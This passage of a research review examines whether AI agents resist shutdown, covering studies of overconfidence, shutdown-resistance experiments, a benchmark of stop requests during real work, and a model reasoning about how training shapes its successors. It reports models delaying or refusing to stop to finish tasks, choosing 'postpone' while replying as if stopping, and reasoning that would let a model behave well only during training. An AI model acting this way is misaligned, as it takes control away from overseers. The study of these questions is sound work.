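Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after seeing its own failures. Yet the models accepted or declined roughly as an agent maximising expected utility would if it believed those estimates. In the theorems' terms, the losses came mainly from false beliefs rather than optimisation error. This gives some support for modelling these systems as agents that act on forecasts. The support is limited because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions, and choosing whether to accept is much easier than searching through millions of plans.

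Some models learned to be more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. However, it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned roughly nothing.

### Checks that resemble the cases already seen

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

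*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 engineering projects with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their work on some cases, but the researchers graded it on others that the models never saw. Afterwards, each model read the log of its run and forecast its grade. All fourteen overestimated, by an average of 21 points out of 100. They also gave ranges that were meant to contain the true grade 80% of the time, but only 55% of the ranges did.

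Most of the error came from models expecting new cases to resemble familiar ones. Their scores fell by 18 points from the visible cases to the hidden ones, while they expected a fall of only 5.5. In about half of the runs, the model had mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but its forecasts were just as far off in those runs. On two projects, the researchers gave models another hour and told some of them to test every change on the visible cases. Those models kept their original work more often but scored no higher.

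The models were much better at comparing their own versions. The version they submitted scored, on average, within 2 points of their best. An agent can therefore choose well between options while misjudging how good they all are, as with Hudson's critic, whose errors cancel if they are the same for every option. But a decision about whether to ask a person depends on the level of the estimate, so the errors don't cancel. The same problem could affect an agent that checks whether an update leaves its off switch working, since it might test the ordinary stop signal many times and never test a weak one.

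Models can be too pessimistic about how quickly they work. In *AgentTime* (2026), three models forecast how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, and most forecasts were too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's median forecast was 15 minutes, but its median running time was 6 minutes. If an agent with that bias learned that it would be shut down in 10 minutes, it would expect to lose unfinished work and might see a reason to resist, even though it would finish with time to spare.

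### A motive or a misread instruction

In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, asking for the next maths problem triggered a shutdown. The dispute over that experiment centres on unfinished work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar experiment it ran with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning.

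| Instructions or situation | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---:|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Also comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and here is how to allow it | 100% |
| Same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the problems are finished | 100% |

The team ran 1,000 trials of each version and concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. The model's written reasoning partly supports this, since in a third of the runs where the model didn't comply, it included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

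A commenter on the post objected that a clear instruction can outweigh a reason to resist without removing it. The model might still work out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and resist whenever nobody had told it not to. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that when people argue that almost any goal favours survival, their reason has always been that an agent can't achieve its goal if it is shut down.

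The commenter is right about the theory. The warehouse robot blocks its button only because it expects to get more work done, so finding no survival drive in a model doesn't show that it has no incentive to resist. The last row of the table doesn't settle the question either. An agent gains nothing by carrying on once the work is finished, so any incentive to resist would disappear, but so would any confusion about which instruction to follow.

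A better test would keep the instructions clear and vary how much work would be lost in a shutdown, or how likely interference is to succeed. A model that resists because of what it would gain should resist more often as the gains grow. Hudson's prompt for language models has the same drawback as the clarified instructions.

It is also hard to predict which wording will get a model to allow shutdown. Developers put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which models are usually meant to prioritize over a user's messages. Yet *The Law of Stop* recounts that most models in Schlatter and colleagues' study resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction made clear that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task.

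For these reasons, the experiments neither confirm nor refute the theorems. The theorems' conclusions follow from a given utility function and set of beliefs, and nobody knows how to write down either for a language model. Clark calls it an open empirical question whether trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown using recordings of agents at work rather than a specially invented task. Some recordings came from benchmarks of programming and command-line tasks, and others from sessions with real developers. They cut each recording at up to ten points and inserted one of six requests to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first have the request's digital signature checked to confirm that it came from an authorised operator. Carrying on with the task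 also counted as a failure to comply.

In 63,000 tests of seven models, the overall failure rates were 0.8% on programming tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. Stopping in response to a fake request counted as a mistake. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

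| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

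The three-step model leaves out this problem because its agent always knows whether the programmers have pressed the button. A real agent has to estimate whether a request is genuine. If stopping for a fake request loses 1 unit and ignoring a genuine one loses 9, the agent should stop whenever it estimates a more than 10% chance that the request is genuine. If it estimates 5% when the true figure is 50%, it ignores the request and loses 4.5 units on average, compared with 0.5 if it had stopped.

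A signature check should remove most of that uncertainty, but only if the agent uses it. On command-line tasks, 38.6% of the failures included a remark that the request looked suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom requested a check.

Other failures can't be due to doubt about the sender, because they came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, or just under 1% of all tests there. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request but postponed stopping because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it. It seems more likely that Kimi delayed in order to finish than that it misunderstood the request. In another case, Kimi received a warning about its computing budget that included an instruction to stop at once, but misread it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running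 out of budget".

In 18.5% of the classified failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but selected the option to postpone. It may have misunderstood the options. Someone who read only the reply would have thought that the model had stopped.

Four of the models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, had no failures in about 3,000 tests each in the developer sessions. If those tests were independent, we could be 95% confident that each model's failure rate was below about 0.1%. But they come from only 50 sessions and six wordings, so the evidence is weaker than that. Claude Fable 5's failure rate rose to 23% on command-line tasks without the signature check, which shows how much one change in the setting can matter.

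The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use.

These tests cover only what an agent does once someone asks it to stop, which is the first of Soares and colleagues' five requirements. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never making the request and still get a perfect score. The tests also place each request where the model will read it, whereas Summer Yue's email agent lost an instruction to wait when it condensed its conversation. Agents that work for long periods would need a test that gives the instruction early and checks whether they still follow it after condensing the conversation.

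### Forecasts about training

Some models now consider how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found GLM-5.3 doing this unprompted in transcripts from standard evaluations at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The tasks did not mention training. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action could be rewarded and so become more common in later versions, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Like the realistic agent that resists correction, it judged actions partly by their effect on its successor.

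In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training would not change those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward.

Such a forecast is correct only if the model correctly predicts whether the episode will be used for training, which behaviour will earn reward, and how the change will carry over to other situations. GLM-5.3 was probably wrong about the first, since these transcripts came from evaluations. Its reasoning alone doesn't show whether it would have been right about the other two. Researchers could test this by asking a model how often it will do something after a planned round of training, then carrying out the training and measuring how often it does.

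Related experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model's self-predictions stay accurate after training changes its behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour. On questions where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly adjusted. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own conduct and found that the training also changed that conduct, so the models' self-descriptions, though improved, partly described their earlier versions. Both experiments tested predictions made after training, whereas an agent deciding whether to accept a change needs to predict its effects in advance.

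An agent that is wrong about whether it is in training can also look safer than it is. Suppose an agent gains 5 units by ignoring a stop command and finishing its task. If it is in training, ignoring the command will also trigger an update that loses it 20 units, as measured by its current goal. The agent will stop if it thinks the chance that it is in training is above 25%. If it wrongly thinks the chance is 50%, it will keep obeying stop commands after its release, until it learns that its training is over.
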